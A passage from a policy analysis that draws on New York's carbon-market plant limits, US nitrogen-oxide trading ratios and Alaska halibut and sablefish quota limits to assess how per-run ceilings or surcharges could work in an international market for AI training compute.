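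When the limits hold some plants back, others generate more electricity to replace them. In New York, 17 generating units had noticeably lower particle emissions because of the limits and 14 had higher emissions. The increases were small, averaging 22 pounds a year, compared with 581 pounds for the reductions. Plants in neighbouring states, especially Pennsylvania, also ran more. The same kind of shift happened in the four-firm example, where B, C and D took up the compute that A could no longer use.

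### Why the limits were so cheap

Adding the plant limits barely changed retail electricity prices and lowered the price of a power-sector allowance by less than 15 cents, from about $24. In the four-firm example, however, a ceiling of 45 lowered the allowance price from 40 to 35.

The study includes no case without trading, so we can't tell from it what share of the gains from trade the plant limits preserve. But the limits hardly changed how many allowances power plants wanted to buy, so they probably preserved nearly all of those gains.

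The sector limits had a more visible cost. Under full trading, every sector paid $26.50 a tonne. With separate markets, homes paid $28.18, power $24.25 and transport $18.40. Cutting the last tonne in homes therefore cost almost $10 more than cutting another tonne in transport would have, but the ban on trade between sectors prevented that saving. The authors accepted the extra cost because separate markets made petrol 10 cents a gallon cheaper. A compute regime that divided allowances into separate pools, such as one for training and one for serving customers, would create similar price gaps.

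A companion brief, Resources for the Future's *Prioritizing Justice in New York’s Cap-Trade-and-Invest*, models the programme with and without power plants in the market, and each version with and without plant limits, to separate the effects of the two choices. The state was considering leaving power plants out because they already need allowances under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern states.

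If the market covers power plants, only 11 of them fail to cut their emissions as fast as the plant limits would require, compared with 54 if it doesn't. The limits add little cost in the first case because the carbon price and the clean energy mandates already produce most of the required cuts, and they have more effect in the second. The brief ranks plants near disadvantaged communities by how much they reduce their particle emissions. For the plant a quarter of the way up from the bottom, plant limits increase the reduction by 58% if the market covers electricity and by 350% if it doesn't.

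But plant limits could not replace the market. The programme encourages people to buy heat pumps and electric cars, which raises electricity demand by about 6%. If power plants are outside the market, their greenhouse gas emissions rise to 15% above the level with no programme. Plant limits don't bring emissions back down to the no-programme level, because plants below their limits can still run more, and together they can raise the total. This is good evidence for combining a market, which controlled total emissions, with plant limits to restrain outliers.

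The brief probably exaggerates how badly things would go without the state market, because it assumes RGGI's carbon price stays at the programme's price floor. Allowances sold for $37.65 at RGGI's September 2026 auction (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*). Even after inflation, that is more than the $26.50 the study expected in New York's own market. At such a price, fewer than 54 plants would probably fall behind.

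### From chimneys to lungs

The pollution people breathe depends on chimney emissions, the wind that carries them away, and reactions in the air that turn sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into more fine particles. Resources for the Future's *Air Quality Impacts of New York State Cap-Trade-and-Invest Design* used an atmospheric model to estimate how the emissions in each case would affect fine particle levels in every census tract, a small area used for population statistics. All changes are relative to 2030 with no programme, so a tract with "worse" air may still have cleaner air than today.

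| Result in 2030 | Power plants left out | Full trading | Restricted trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts with a large improvement (over 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre) | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| Tracts with slightly worse air (by 0.01 micrograms) | 14% | 2% | 6% |

Restricted trading gave more people much cleaner air and had the best annual average for every type of community in the analysis. But it left three times as many tracts slightly worse off as full trading did. Most of these were in western New York. The researchers found no net increase in the state's emissions that would explain this, and they suspect atmospheric chemistry, including pollution from other states.

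Full trading also produced the largest improvement in peak pollution for every type of community, measured by the eighth-worst day of the year in each tract. The authors warn that this may be a fluke, because they modelled only one year and the official measure averages three. Still, these results give a regulator who cares most about peak pollution no reason to prefer the restricted design.

These results do not isolate the effect of the plant limits either. The restricted case also forced larger cuts in home heating, which burns fuel in the middle of dense neighbourhoods, and the greatest improvements were in New York City, so the sector limits may well account for much of the benefit.

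### Did trading create hot spots in California?

The fear that trading concentrates pollution comes largely from California, which has had an economy-wide carbon market since 2013. The evidence there is mixed. A 2022 study by Pastor and colleagues, described in a review by Krupnick and colleagues, found that plants near disadvantaged communities had improved more slowly than those in wealthier places, and that many had increased their pollution. But Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated in 2023 that the market had narrowed the gap in air quality between disadvantaged communities and others.

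These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Pastor and colleagues compared how fast different places improved, while Hernandez-Cortes and Meng compared what happened with what would have happened without the market. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 90 near poor neighbourhoods and from 100 to 80 elsewhere, so that the poor neighbourhoods fall behind. If emissions without the market would have been 100 near poor neighbourhoods and 85 elsewhere, the market has still narrowed the gap from 15 to 10. The studies also used different measures, emissions from plants in one and air quality in the other.

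The second comparison is the right one for judging whether trading caused the problem, but it is harder to make because nobody can observe California without its carbon market. The cause may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a neighbourhood needs extra protection.

Burtraw and Roy (2023), in *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?*, disagree with Pastor and colleagues more directly. They found that, overall, emissions from plants in disadvantaged communities had fallen at least as fast as the state average. The choice of plants, years, pollutants and average could explain part of the difference. In the New York results, the same plant limits can appear to produce an improvement of nine percentage points or of less than two, depending on which average is used.

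But Burtraw and Roy also found notable outliers, often in densely populated areas. Plant limits are meant for these cases, so the argument for them doesn't depend on who is right about the average. Burtraw and Roy estimated that such limits would probably have little effect on California's allowance market, much as in New York. Resources for the Future's later report on the California market, *Designing for Uncertainty*, examined plant limits again at the suggestion of the state's environmental justice advisers. All of this evidence comes from models.

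### New York in late 2026

New York has neither the market nor the plant limits. State officials drafted rules for the market but never released them, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. The climate act required regulations by the end of 2024. The state missed that deadline, and a trial court then ordered it to issue the regulations by early 2026 unless the law changed (Ballotpedia, 2026).

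On 26 May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the law that moved the deadline to the end of 2028 and replaced the 2030 target with a 60% cut by 2040, "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective" (BCLP's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026)). The environment department must now consider whether a carbon market is feasible but does not have to create one, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*. If the state takes until the deadline, no programme would start before 2029.

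The amendments also give less weight to methane, much of which leaks from the natural gas supply. Peter Harckham, who chairs the state senate's environment committee, said the change would reduce the pressure to close some of the most polluting plants (Tullis and Hughes (2026), in *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay*). For now, the state's power plants still need RGGI allowances. New York was the first member to adopt stricter RGGI rules, which lower the regional cap starting in 2027 (Courtin (2026), in *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*).

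Plant limits have not settled the political argument over trading either. The New York City Environmental Justice Alliance considers them an essential part of any carbon market, but NY Renews' *Cap and Invest Guardrails* calls for both plant limits and a ban on trading allowances. It also calls for higher allowance prices in disadvantaged communities, which would be a surcharge rather than a fixed limit. NY Renews supports a bill that would ban trading and set lower limits for plants in or within five miles of these communities.

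Tietenberg thought local air rules would reassure people about sulfur trading, but in New York some of the people who most need reassurance would prefer no trading at all. Krupnick and colleagues were unable to model a carbon market without trading, so their study can't show how much a ban on trading would cost or how much cleaner the air would be. A compute treaty could meet similar opposition from governments or campaigners who see any sale of allowances as a way for rich developers to escape limits, even if buying allowances could not raise the limit on a single training run.

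### From power plants to training runs

The most encouraging result, that limits on each plant cost almost nothing, is the least likely to carry over to compute. In the New York model, a carbon price pushes nearly every plant far below its limit, so the limits constrain only a few. In a compute market, the leading developer would want to exceed any ceiling low enough to matter, as firm A did. The New York result would apply only if the ceiling were so high that developers rarely wanted to exceed it.

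Emissions would rise in neighbouring states under New York's design, and the equivalent problem would be worse for compute. In the companion brief, higher emissions elsewhere cancel 42% to 49% of the greenhouse gas reductions from plant limits. In the main study, which covers the whole programme, power plants in other states add slightly more greenhouse gas than New York's plants cut. The main study's comparison includes the extra electricity needed for the programme's heat pumps and electric cars, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

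But even if a plant in Pennsylvania replaces all the electricity from one in the Bronx, people in the Bronx still get cleaner air. A ceiling on training runs offers no such local benefit, because if a developer moves a forbidden run to a country outside the treaty, the resulting model could be just as dangerous to everyone else.

Both designs also limit something easy to count to control something harder to measure. New York's plant limits apply to carbon dioxide, although fine particles do the local damage. This works fairly well because a plant's carbon and particle emissions tend to rise and fall together. The relation between compute and capability is much less stable because algorithms keep improving.

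A power plant is also a physical facility at a fixed site, so its owner can't split it into two smaller plants on paper, and building a second plant next door would take years and new permits. Even so, a limit on each plant doesn't guarantee clean air for a neighbourhood with several of them, and Krupnick and colleagues warn that emissions increases at plants close together could matter to the people living around them. An AI developer can create the equivalent much more easily, by splitting one training run into several. A compute ceiling therefore needs rules for adding up related runs, while New York could enforce its limits plant by plant.

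## Paying more than one allowance per unit: US interstate air pollution rules

Under New York's design, no plant could exceed its own limit by buying allowances. For nitrogen oxides, which drift across state lines, American regulators have usually let a power plant exceed a limit if its owner gives up two or three allowances, instead of one, for each extra ton. A compute regulator could apply a similar trading ratio to the leading developer's purchases.

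Nitrogen oxides come mostly from power plants, industrial boilers and vehicles. In summer sunlight they help to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, so the rules cap emissions from May to September. A ton does more harm on a hot day upwind of a city than on a cool day far from one, but a regional cap on the summer's total doesn't control when or where in the region each ton is emitted. Regulators added the extra allowance requirements to deal with this.

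### A discount on saved allowances

In 1999, a group of northeastern states started a market in which plants could save unused allowances for later summers. The states worried that owners would use their savings all at once in a hot year, when electricity demand and ozone both peak. They therefore discounted the savings whenever the total exceeded 10% of the region's annual cap. Owners could then use only part of their savings at one allowance per ton, and had to give up two allowances per ton for the rest. The part they could use at face value was

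share at face value = 10% of the annual cap ÷ total saved allowances.

The Environmental Protection Agency's 2004 review, *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program*, gives an example with a cap of 300,000 allowances and 35,000 saved allowances. The share of saved allowances usable at face value is 30,000 (10% of the cap) ÷ 35,000, or 86%. A plant with 1,000 saved allowances could use 860 at face value and the other 140 at half value, enough to cover 930 tons.

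Savings grew every year, so the share of saved allowances that counted at face value shrank, reaching 27% by 2002. Owners used 26,505 allowances at the two-for-one rate between 2000 and 2002. About 90% of those would soon have become worthless, because the states did not carry all savings over into the programme that replaced this one in 2003, so their owners lost little by using two where one would normally do. Their use is therefore weak evidence that many owners were giving up two allowances for one in order to pollute more, especially since total emissions were below the cap every summer.

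The other 2,600 are harder to explain. Saved allowances sold for only $150 to $250 less than new ones. If a new allowance cost $1,000, an owner could have sold two saved ones for $750 to $850 each, bought a new one and come out at least $500 ahead. Many owners probably didn't think it worth the trouble, since half of these transactions involved six allowances or fewer.

Industrial plants produced about 6% of the emissions but used about a quarter of these 2,600 allowances. A company with several power plants could move allowances between them to avoid the discount, while the owner of a single factory could not. EPA thought the numbers were too small to show a clear pattern. Still, they are a reason for caution about using a trading ratio to restrain the largest AI developers, who would also be the best able to avoid it.

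The federal programme that followed eventually covered 20 states and kept the discount, which applied every summer from 2005 to 2008. The table's 2005 figures come from EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program* (2017), and the rest come from the agency's reports on the next three seasons.

| Summer | Saved allowances usable at face value | Extra allowances surrendered | Emissions (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
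| 2005 | 25% | 4,168 | 549 |
| 2006 | 27% | 1,950 | 508 |
| 2007 | 24% | 2,626 | 506 |
| 2008 | 22% | 1,329 | 481 |

The extra allowances came to about 0.5% of what owners surrendered for their emissions over the four summers. Emissions in 2008 were 43% lower than in 2003 and 9% below the cap, according to EPA (2009). The discount can't have contributed much to this, because owners had so many new allowances that they rarely needed their saved ones.

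Allowance prices fell too, from about $2,725 at the start of 2006 to about $900 at the end. EPA (2007) attributed the fall partly to lower electricity demand and cheap natural gas, and partly to a new programme due to start in 2009, which would accept saved allowances one for one. Once owners expected the discount to end, they had good reason to wait to use their saved allowances. In 2006, saved allowances began to trade for more than the discount implied, because buyers valued them for use after 2009. EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program Report* (2008) lists the end of the discount among the reasons savings kept growing. By the end of 2008, owners had saved more than half a year's worth of allowances.

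An AI developer that expected a surcharge to end could likewise save its allowances until then and use several years' worth on one enormous run. Repealing a per-run ceiling would create the same danger if developers could save allowances. A regulator could prevent this in both cases by making allowances expire at the end of each year.

### Three allowances for each excess ton

In 2008, emissions across the region were well below the cap, but plants in six states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, together emitted 23,927 tons more than their states' budgets. The owners broke no rules, since they had allowances to cover their emissions. But the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop contributing significantly to bad air in other states, and a regional market can't guarantee that. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court struck down the programme planned for 2009, though it later let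 the programme run until EPA could write a replacement.

The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, lets companies trade across state lines but requires extra allowances when a state's emissions exceed its assurance level, which is its budget plus a margin for unusual years. According to EPA's *CSAPR Assurance Provision*, the companies responsible must surrender two allowances for each ton above that level in addition to the one they already owe, for a total of three.

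EPA treats plants with the same official representative as one group, and only groups that exceed their own share of the assurance level owe additional allowances. EPA's *Cross-State Air Pollution Rule (CSAPR) Fact Sheet* (2019) describes a state 200 tons over its assurance level. A group responsible for a quarter of that excess, or 50 tons, owes 100 additional allowances.

A group that exceeds its share surrenders no extra allowances if other plants keep the state's total below the assurance level. The rule therefore limits shifts in emissions between states but not between companies within a state. If a compute treaty used the same rule for national quotas, an American developer could use most of the American quota without surrendering extra allowances, if other American developers used little.

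Plants in Mississippi exceeded the state's assurance level for summer nitrogen oxides in 2019, according to EPA's *Administration of Cross-State Air Pollution Rule Trading Program Assurance Provisions* (2020). The following year's notice, *Administration of Cross-State Air Pollution Rule Trading Program Assurance Provisions* (2021), lists both Mississippi and Missouri. The programme covered 22 states, so the surcharge affected few of them, but it did not stop Mississippi from exceeding its level two years in a row.

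Cheap allowances may help explain why. Congressional Research Service's *The Clean Air Act's Good Neighbor Provision* (2018) noted that allowances cost less than cutting another ton of emissions, which could lead to higher emissions. Suppose an allowance costs $200 and cutting a ton costs $800. Even at three allowances per ton, the owner saves $200 per ton by polluting. A trading ratio multiplies the market price, so it has the least effect when allowances are plentiful. A generous cap in the early years of a compute market would likewise make the surcharge on the leading developer small.

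### A surcharge for individual days

EPA's Good Neighbor Plan of 2023 came closer to a limit on each unit. It covered 23 states and, according to EPA (2023), would have cut the cap for power plants to half of their 2021 emissions by 2027. It also set a daily limit for large coal-fired units so that owners would run their pollution controls consistently instead of turning them down and using allowances.

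According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the limit for coal units above 100 megawatts was 0.14 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units (mmBtu) of fuel energy. Once a unit's emissions above this rate added up to more than 50 tons in a season, its owner had to surrender three allowances for each further ton. EPA allowed the 50 tons because even well-controlled units exceed the rate when they start up or shut down. The three-allowance requirement would have applied from 2024 to units that already had the most effective controls, and by 2030 to the others.

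For example, a 500-megawatt unit running all day burns roughly 120,000 mmBtu of coal, so the limit allows it 8.4 tons. If it emits 0.20 pounds per mmBtu, it releases 12 tons, 3.6 over the limit. Thirty such days produce an excess of 108 tons. The owner surrenders the normal one allowance per ton for the first 50 tons of that excess and three per ton for the other 58 (174 allowances).

Like a per-run ceiling, this limit applied to each unit no matter how many allowances its owner held, but the owner could still exceed it by surrendering extra allowances.

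Upwind states challenged the plan, and the Supreme Court suspended it in 2024 in *Ohio v. EPA* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Air Transport Rules*, 2026). EPA then revised its regulations to carry out the suspension (EPA, 2024), and by January 2025 no state had to make the plan's cuts, according to the agency. In January 2026, EPA began to roll the plan back by proposing to approve eight states' own plans instead (EPA, *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*, 2026). The suspension came during the first summer of the daily surcharge, so there is no useful evidence of how owners would have responded to the surcharge.

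The Court's majority thought EPA had probably failed to explain why the plan would still make sense if many of the 23 states dropped out, as a dozen already had because of other lawsuits. A compute treaty could have the same problem, because negotiators would choose a trading ratio for a particular set of countries and developers, and the ratio might be far too high or too low after a few of them left.

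### What the ratio should be

Two and three are round numbers that regulators chose to discourage certain behaviour. Economists have a more exact rule for cases where the harm from a unit depends on who emits it. If a ton from plant A does twice as much damage as a ton from plant B, A should have to give up two of B's allowances to emit one more ton. In general,

efficient ratio = harm from one more unit at the buyer ÷ harm from one more unit at the seller.

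At this ratio, a small trade leaves total harm unchanged, and companies trade only if it saves them money. *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (Muller and Mendelsohn, 2009) estimates how much damage an additional ton of pollution from each of about 10,000 American sources would do. It calculates that trading sulfur dioxide at ratios based on these damages, instead of one for one, would be worth $310 million to $940 million a year.

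In a compute market, the ratio would have to depend on the size of the run as well as the buyer, as in the size-based version of Christoph's permit multiplier. If a unit of compute adds three times as much danger to a 60-unit run as to a 5-unit run, the ratio between them should be three. Muller and Mendelsohn could use models of the atmosphere and decades of health research, but nobody has comparable estimates for training runs.

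Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets*, showed that the ratio of damages is the best trading ratio if the regulator knows every company's costs. If only the companies know their costs, a different ratio usually works better, even with good estimates of harm. Holland and Yates calculated improved ratios for a global carbon market and a regional nitrogen market, and found that the benefits ranged from substantial to trivial.

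*Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) estimates that damage-based ratios would have produced a worse result than one-for-one trading in the same nitrogen oxide programme that discounted saved allowances. Damage-based ratios keep total harm close to the level the regulator chose in advance, even if achieving it turns out to be far more expensive than expected. One-for-one trading allows more harm where cuts are unexpectedly expensive, which is sometimes the better outcome.

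A compute regulator would know even less than EPA did about harm and about what compute is worth to developers. This is an argument against finely calibrated ratios, but it does not rule out a simple surcharge to discourage the largest buyer.

### A ratio of 1.5 in the four-firm market

In the four-firm example, A started with 25 of the 100 allowances and bought another 35 under free trade. Suppose A must now give up 1.5 allowances for each unit of compute it buys, and the extra half disappears. A stops buying when another unit is worth 1.5 times the allowance price p, which happens at 100 − 1.5p units. The other three firms together want 160 − 3p. The market balances when A's original allowances, the allowances A buys and those the other firms use add up to 100:

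25 + 1.5 × (75 − 1.5p) + (160 − 3p) = 100

This gives a price of 37.6. A uses 43.6 units, B 32.4, C 12.4 and D 2.4. A gives up 27.9 allowances for 18.6 of its units, so the regulator retires the extra 9.3 and the firms use only 90.7 units in total.

| Rule | A's use | Total use | Allowance price | Gain from trade kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 60 | 100 | 40 | 100% |
| Ceiling of 45 | 45 | 100 | 35 | 86% |
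| Ratio of 1.5, extra allowances retired | 43.6 | 90.7 | 37.6 | 51% |
| Ratio of 1.5, extra allowances reissued | 46.7 | 100 | 35.6 | 89% |

The ratio restrains A about as much as the ceiling does, but it loses far more value: 515 of the 1,050 gained from free trade. About 386 of that loss comes from retiring allowances, because even a perfectly efficient market would produce that much less value with 90.7 units than with 100. The other 129 comes from misallocation, since A's last unit is worth 56 to A while the other firms' last units are worth 38 to them.

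Whether the 386 is a loss depends on what the regulator wants. Retiring allowances tightens the aggregate cap, which leaves less compute for experiments and for running finished models. A regulator worried about total compute might welcome that. One that only wants to restrain A can reissue the extra allowances, for instance by auction. The result is then the same as under a ceiling of 46.7, and the surcharge of 17.8 that A pays on each unit it buys equals its shadow price under that ceiling.

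If A can split its work among several runs without loss, a ceiling of 45 units per run leaves it with 60% of the compute. The ratio still holds A to 43.6 units, or 48% of the compute in use, because A pays the surcharge however it uses what it buys. So a ratio can limit the leader's share where a ceiling doesn't. But A pays the same surcharge on compute for serving customers as on compute for training a larger model, and it may still put all 43.6 units into a single run.

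The ratio applies only to purchases, so it would have had no effect if A had started with 60 allowances. A developer that expected such a surcharge would therefore lobby for a larger free allocation.

### Price or quantity

The next table shows how A's use of compute changes with the value of its first unit, which was 100 in the original example. The regulator retires the extra allowances.

| Value of A's first unit | Free trade | Ratio of 1.5 | Ceiling of 45 |
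|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45 | 32 | 45 |
| 100 | 60 | 44 | 45 |
| 150 | 90 | 66 | 45 |

If A values compute less than the regulator expected, the ceiling doesn't restrict A, but the ratio still does. If A makes a discovery that raises the value it places on compute to 150, the ratio lets it use 66 units in a single run. The allowance price rises to 56, which increases the surcharge, but A can afford it. However much money A had, it could not get past 75 units, because it would then have bought every allowance. If the regulator reissued the extra allowances, A could keep buying them back and approach 100 units.

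Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a regulator that is unsure of companies' costs should set a price and when it should fix a quantity. Applied to A's compute, and with v and h constant, his result is

advantage of a fixed surcharge over a fixed quantity = σ² × (v − h) ÷ 2v².

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about what compute is worth to A. As A uses more compute, the net benefit of giving A another unit falls at rate v, and the harm from another unit rises at rate h. A surcharge is better than a fixed quantity if v is larger than h, and worse if v is smaller.

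In the example, v is 4/3, because each unit that moves to A lowers the value of the next unit to A by 1 and raises the value of the next unit to the other firms by 1/3. Suppose the regulator aims for 45 units but may have misjudged the value of compute to A by 20 in either direction. With a fixed surcharge, A would use 30 or 60 units. If every unit does the same harm, h is zero and the surcharge is better than a fixed limit of 45 units by 150 on average, because A uses more compute when it is worth more. If each additional unit does 4 more harm than the one before, h is 4 and the surcharge is worse by 300 on average.

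The choice between a surcharge and a ceiling therefore depends on how quickly the danger grows with the size of the run. If it grows gradually, a surcharge lets the developer go ahead when a larger run is valuable enough to justify the risk. If it rises steeply just above the target, a ceiling is much safer, because a surcharge fails when a developer most wants a larger run.

MIRI's image of a cliff in the fog is a more difficult case. If the cliff is equally likely to be at any size within some range, each additional unit of compute adds the same risk, so h is zero and Weitzman's formula supports a surcharge. But the surcharge would have to equal the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost, and that could be far more than any developer could pay. A ratio of two or three ties the surcharge to the market price of an allowance, which is unrelated to the cost of a catastrophe.

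## Limits on each boat and each owner: Alaska halibut and sablefish quotas

Under a trading ratio, a rich enough buyer can pay to exceed a limit. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries, regulators set limits for each boat and each owner, and no one can buy a higher limit. Fishers have traded quota there since 1995, so there are decades of evidence on how such limits work alongside a market.

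Before 1995, regulators controlled the catch by shortening the season. More boats kept joining, and eventually some halibut seasons lasted only 24 hours. The government then gave past participants quota shares, which they could keep or sell. Each share entitles its owner to a fixed percentage of the year's catch limit in one area. For example, someone with 0.1% of the quota in an area with a limit of 10 million pounds may land 10,000 pounds.

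Officials wanted trading to shrink a fleet that had far too many boats. But *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management*, in Resources, explains that there was also concern that large operators would buy out small ones. The rules therefore restrict both the trading and the use of quota.

### Boats, owners, classes and blocks

The current rules are in *Limitations on use of QS and IFQ* on eCFR, the federal government's online copy of its regulations. They state the ownership limits in quota units. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016) converts these limits into percentages of the quota that existed in 1996.

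| Limit | Halibut | Sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one boat may land in a year | 0.5% of the total catch limit | 1% of the total catch limit |
| Most quota that one person may use | 0.5% in the Gulf of Alaska, 1.5% in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands | 1% |
| Most blocks that one person may hold in an area | 3 | 2 |

Southeast Alaska has additional limits of 1% of the local catch for each boat and 1% of the local quota for each owner.

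The boat limit protects crew jobs and openings for newcomers, while the ownership limit prevents a few people from controlling much of the fishery.

Most quota also belongs to a vessel class, which preserves a mix of large and small boats. Owners of Class A quota can use a boat of any size, including one that processes fish at sea, and can lease their quota out. Companies can buy Class A quota. Classes B, C and D are for progressively smaller boats that deliver their catch to shore, and the quota owner normally has to be on board. Class D, which exists only for halibut, was originally for boats of up to 35 feet.

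A block is a small package of quota that the owner can only sell whole. People whose first allocation came to less than about 20,000 pounds of fish received it as a block. Someone who owns ordinary quota may hold only one block in the same area. These rules keep small packages on the market for newcomers and make it harder to build a large holding from many small ones.

### When one boat is not enough

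In 2015, the boat limit for halibut was 85,685 pounds. Suppose a boat owner had 60,000 pounds of quota and a friend had 40,000, and they wanted to save money by sharing her boat. Once the boat had landed 85,685 pounds, they would have had to catch the remaining 14,315 pounds from a second boat or leave them uncaught.

But if she had owned all 100,000 pounds herself, she could have landed them from one boat, because the regulations exempt a single holder whose own quota exceeds the boat limit. At 2015 catch levels, the ownership limits would have allowed her to own that much if she held quota in both the Gulf and the Bering Sea. The boat limit therefore restrains people who pool their quota, but the ownership limit is the only restraint on someone whose own quota exceeds the boat limit.

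A compute rule with the same exemption would fail at its main task, which is to limit the size of single training runs. In the four-firm example, A could put all 60 of its units into one run, while smaller firms could not pool their allowances to match it.

The boat limit also serves a different purpose from a per-run ceiling. Regulators want people to spread their catch over more boats because a second boat needs a second crew, not because catching a fish from a large boat does more harm, whereas splitting a training run can defeat the ceiling.

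Because the boat limit is a percentage, it rises and falls with the total catch. One boat could land about 295,000 pounds of halibut in 2003 but only 80,000 in 2014, after regulators cut the catch limit by almost three-quarters. If a compute treaty set its limit on single runs as a percentage of a total that grew fourfold a year, as in Plan A, the largest legal run would also grow fourfold a year.

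The ownership limits were originally percentages of the total quota, so someone close to a limit could exceed it without buying anything if the total shrank. Regulators therefore restated the limits as fixed numbers of quota units, in 1997 for halibut and in 2002 for sablefish (Federal Register 2002).

### What the restrictions cost

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimated how much the class and block rules reduce the value of quota. They compared the price of restricted quota with the price of quota that is almost free of these rules. A pound of either kind entitles its owner to catch the same amount of fish, so a difference in price should show how much the rules reduce profit.

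Kroetz and colleagues compared quota sales from 2000 to 2011, adjusting for area, year and season, and gave more weight to large sales and large parts of the market. Among halibut quota outside blocks, Class B sold for $2.63 a pound less than Class A, Class C for $3.04 less and Class D for $5.24 less. Putting Class C quota in a block lowered its price by another $2.19 a pound. They then multiplied each price gap by the number of pounds the rule covered.

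| Loss in value, in 2012 dollars | Halibut | Sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Class rules | $73 million | $36 million |
| Block rules | $28 million | $8 million |
| Both sets of rules together | $117 million | $39 million |
| Combined loss as a share of value without the rules | 25% | 9% |

The combined loss isn't the sum of the separate losses because the rules affect one another. Value here means the present value of all future profits, after paying every cost of fishing and a normal return on investment. (The council's review repeats the percentages but mistakenly describes them as shares of a single year's revenue.)

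Boat size probably explains less of the loss than the name "vessel class" suggests. During the study period, owners of Class A halibut quota landed all of it from boats of the same lengths and types as those used for Class B. The $2.63 difference between the two classes therefore probably reflects Class A owners' freedom to lease their quota, own it through a company or stay ashore.

The estimate for halibut is based on few sales of unrestricted (Class A) quota, which made up only about 1% of the sales with a recorded price. It also assumes that all the quota would be worth as much as Class A quota if the rules disappeared. That could exaggerate the loss, because the few people who can buy unrestricted quota may be the ones who value it most.

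The study does not measure the effect of the boat limit, which is the closest match to a per-run ceiling. The boat limit also applies to Class A quota, so it could lower the price of all quota without creating a price gap that would show up in the study. Kroetz and colleagues left out the ownership limits because of evidence that fishers find ways around them.

Like the New York study, this one includes no case without trading, so the 25% and 9% figures are not shares of the gains from trade.

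### Half the boats left

The number of boats fell sharply despite the limits. These figures come from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, and the last row excludes Class A quota.

| | Halibut, 1995 | Halibut, 2014 | Sablefish, 1995 | Sablefish, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active boats | 2,060 | 920 | 615 | 315 |
| Quota owners | 4,534 | 2,522 | 1,054 | 836 |
| Boats within 10% of the main boat limit | 14 | 48 | 12 | 20 |
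| Share of the catch landed by the top quarter of boats | 76% | 72% | 77% | 63% |
| Share of the catch limit landed by hired skippers | 13% | 40% | 13% | 55% |

The halibut fleet had already shrunk from about 3,350 boats in the early 1990s. Many people had received too little quota in the first allocation to make a fishing trip worthwhile, so they sold it or fished from someone else's boat.

With a boat limit of 0.5%, it takes roughly 200 boats to land the whole halibut catch, and with the 1% limit for sablefish, it takes about 100. Both fleets were still far larger in 2014, and only 5% or 6% of boats were close to the main limit. Other rules and the economics of fishing must have kept most of the remaining boats in business. The exception was sablefish in southeast Alaska, where the share of boats close to the local limit rose from 3% in 1995 to 21% in 2014.

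Although the fleets shrank, the largest boats' share of the catch did not grow. One reason may be that as boats leave, the average remaining boat's share gets closer to the boat limit. A halibut boat at the limit could land about ten times the average in 1995 but less than five times the average by 2014, because the average boat's share had more than doubled.

Limits on the largest participants do little to keep the smallest in the market. In the four-firm example, firm D still sold most of its allowances under a ceiling of 45. A compute market could likewise lose many of its small developers while the largest run and the leader's share stayed the same.

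The council thinks the fleets would probably have shrunk further without limits, but it could not estimate by how much. It suspects the block rules stopped many people from buying more quota long before they reached the ownership limits.

### Counting quota held through companies

At the end of 2015, nine of the 2,208 owners of halibut quota in the Gulf and 13 of the 819 owners of sablefish quota were above the ownership limit or within 10% of it. These counts ignore quota that people held through companies, so the true numbers may be higher.

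The law counts company holdings by adding the quota in a person's own name to that person's portion of any quota held by companies. Suppose someone owns 51% of two companies that each hold 0.95% of the sablefish quota. Her portion is 0.97%, just under the 1% limit, but she may control the full 1.9% if the other investors leave decisions to her. A parent-company test like the one in the US chip rule would count all 1.9%.

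People whose first allocation exceeded the ownership limit could keep the excess but not buy more, and anyone who bought quota from them had to stay within the limit. One sablefish owner started with four times the limit. The number of sablefish owners above the limit fell from ten in 1995 to two in 2015. A compute regulator could bring a dominant developer under a holding limit in the same gradual way, though twenty years would be far too slow for AI.

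### Owners who stay ashore

Regulators wanted most quota to belong to people who fished it themselves. They required owners to be on board and, from 1998, banned most leasing of quota outside Class A. But people who had received quota in the first allocation could hire a skipper instead, even for quota they bought later.

This exception explains much of the growth in hired skippers. In southeast Alaska, where it did not apply to individual owners, hired skippers landed only 2.5% of the halibut in 2014, compared with 43% in the neighbouring area. (Both figures exclude Class A quota.)

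A quota owner who hired a skipper had to own at least 20% of the boat. From 2002, indirect ownership counted too, so someone who owned half of a company that owned 40% of a boat met the requirement. According to the council, many quota owners held their stake in the boat only for the fishing trip. In 2014, regulators required owners to have held the stake for 12 months and stopped them from hiring skippers to fish most quota bought after February 2010.

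Some owners may then have turned to another exception, the medical lease, which lets people lease out their quota if they are too ill to fish or have to care for a relative. The number using it rose from 86 in 2014 to 110 in 2015. Three people had used medical leases in eight of the first nine years. Owners who leased out quota this way received about half the money from the catch on average. Under the current eCFR text, most people who have had a medical lease in any three of the previous seven years cannot get another.

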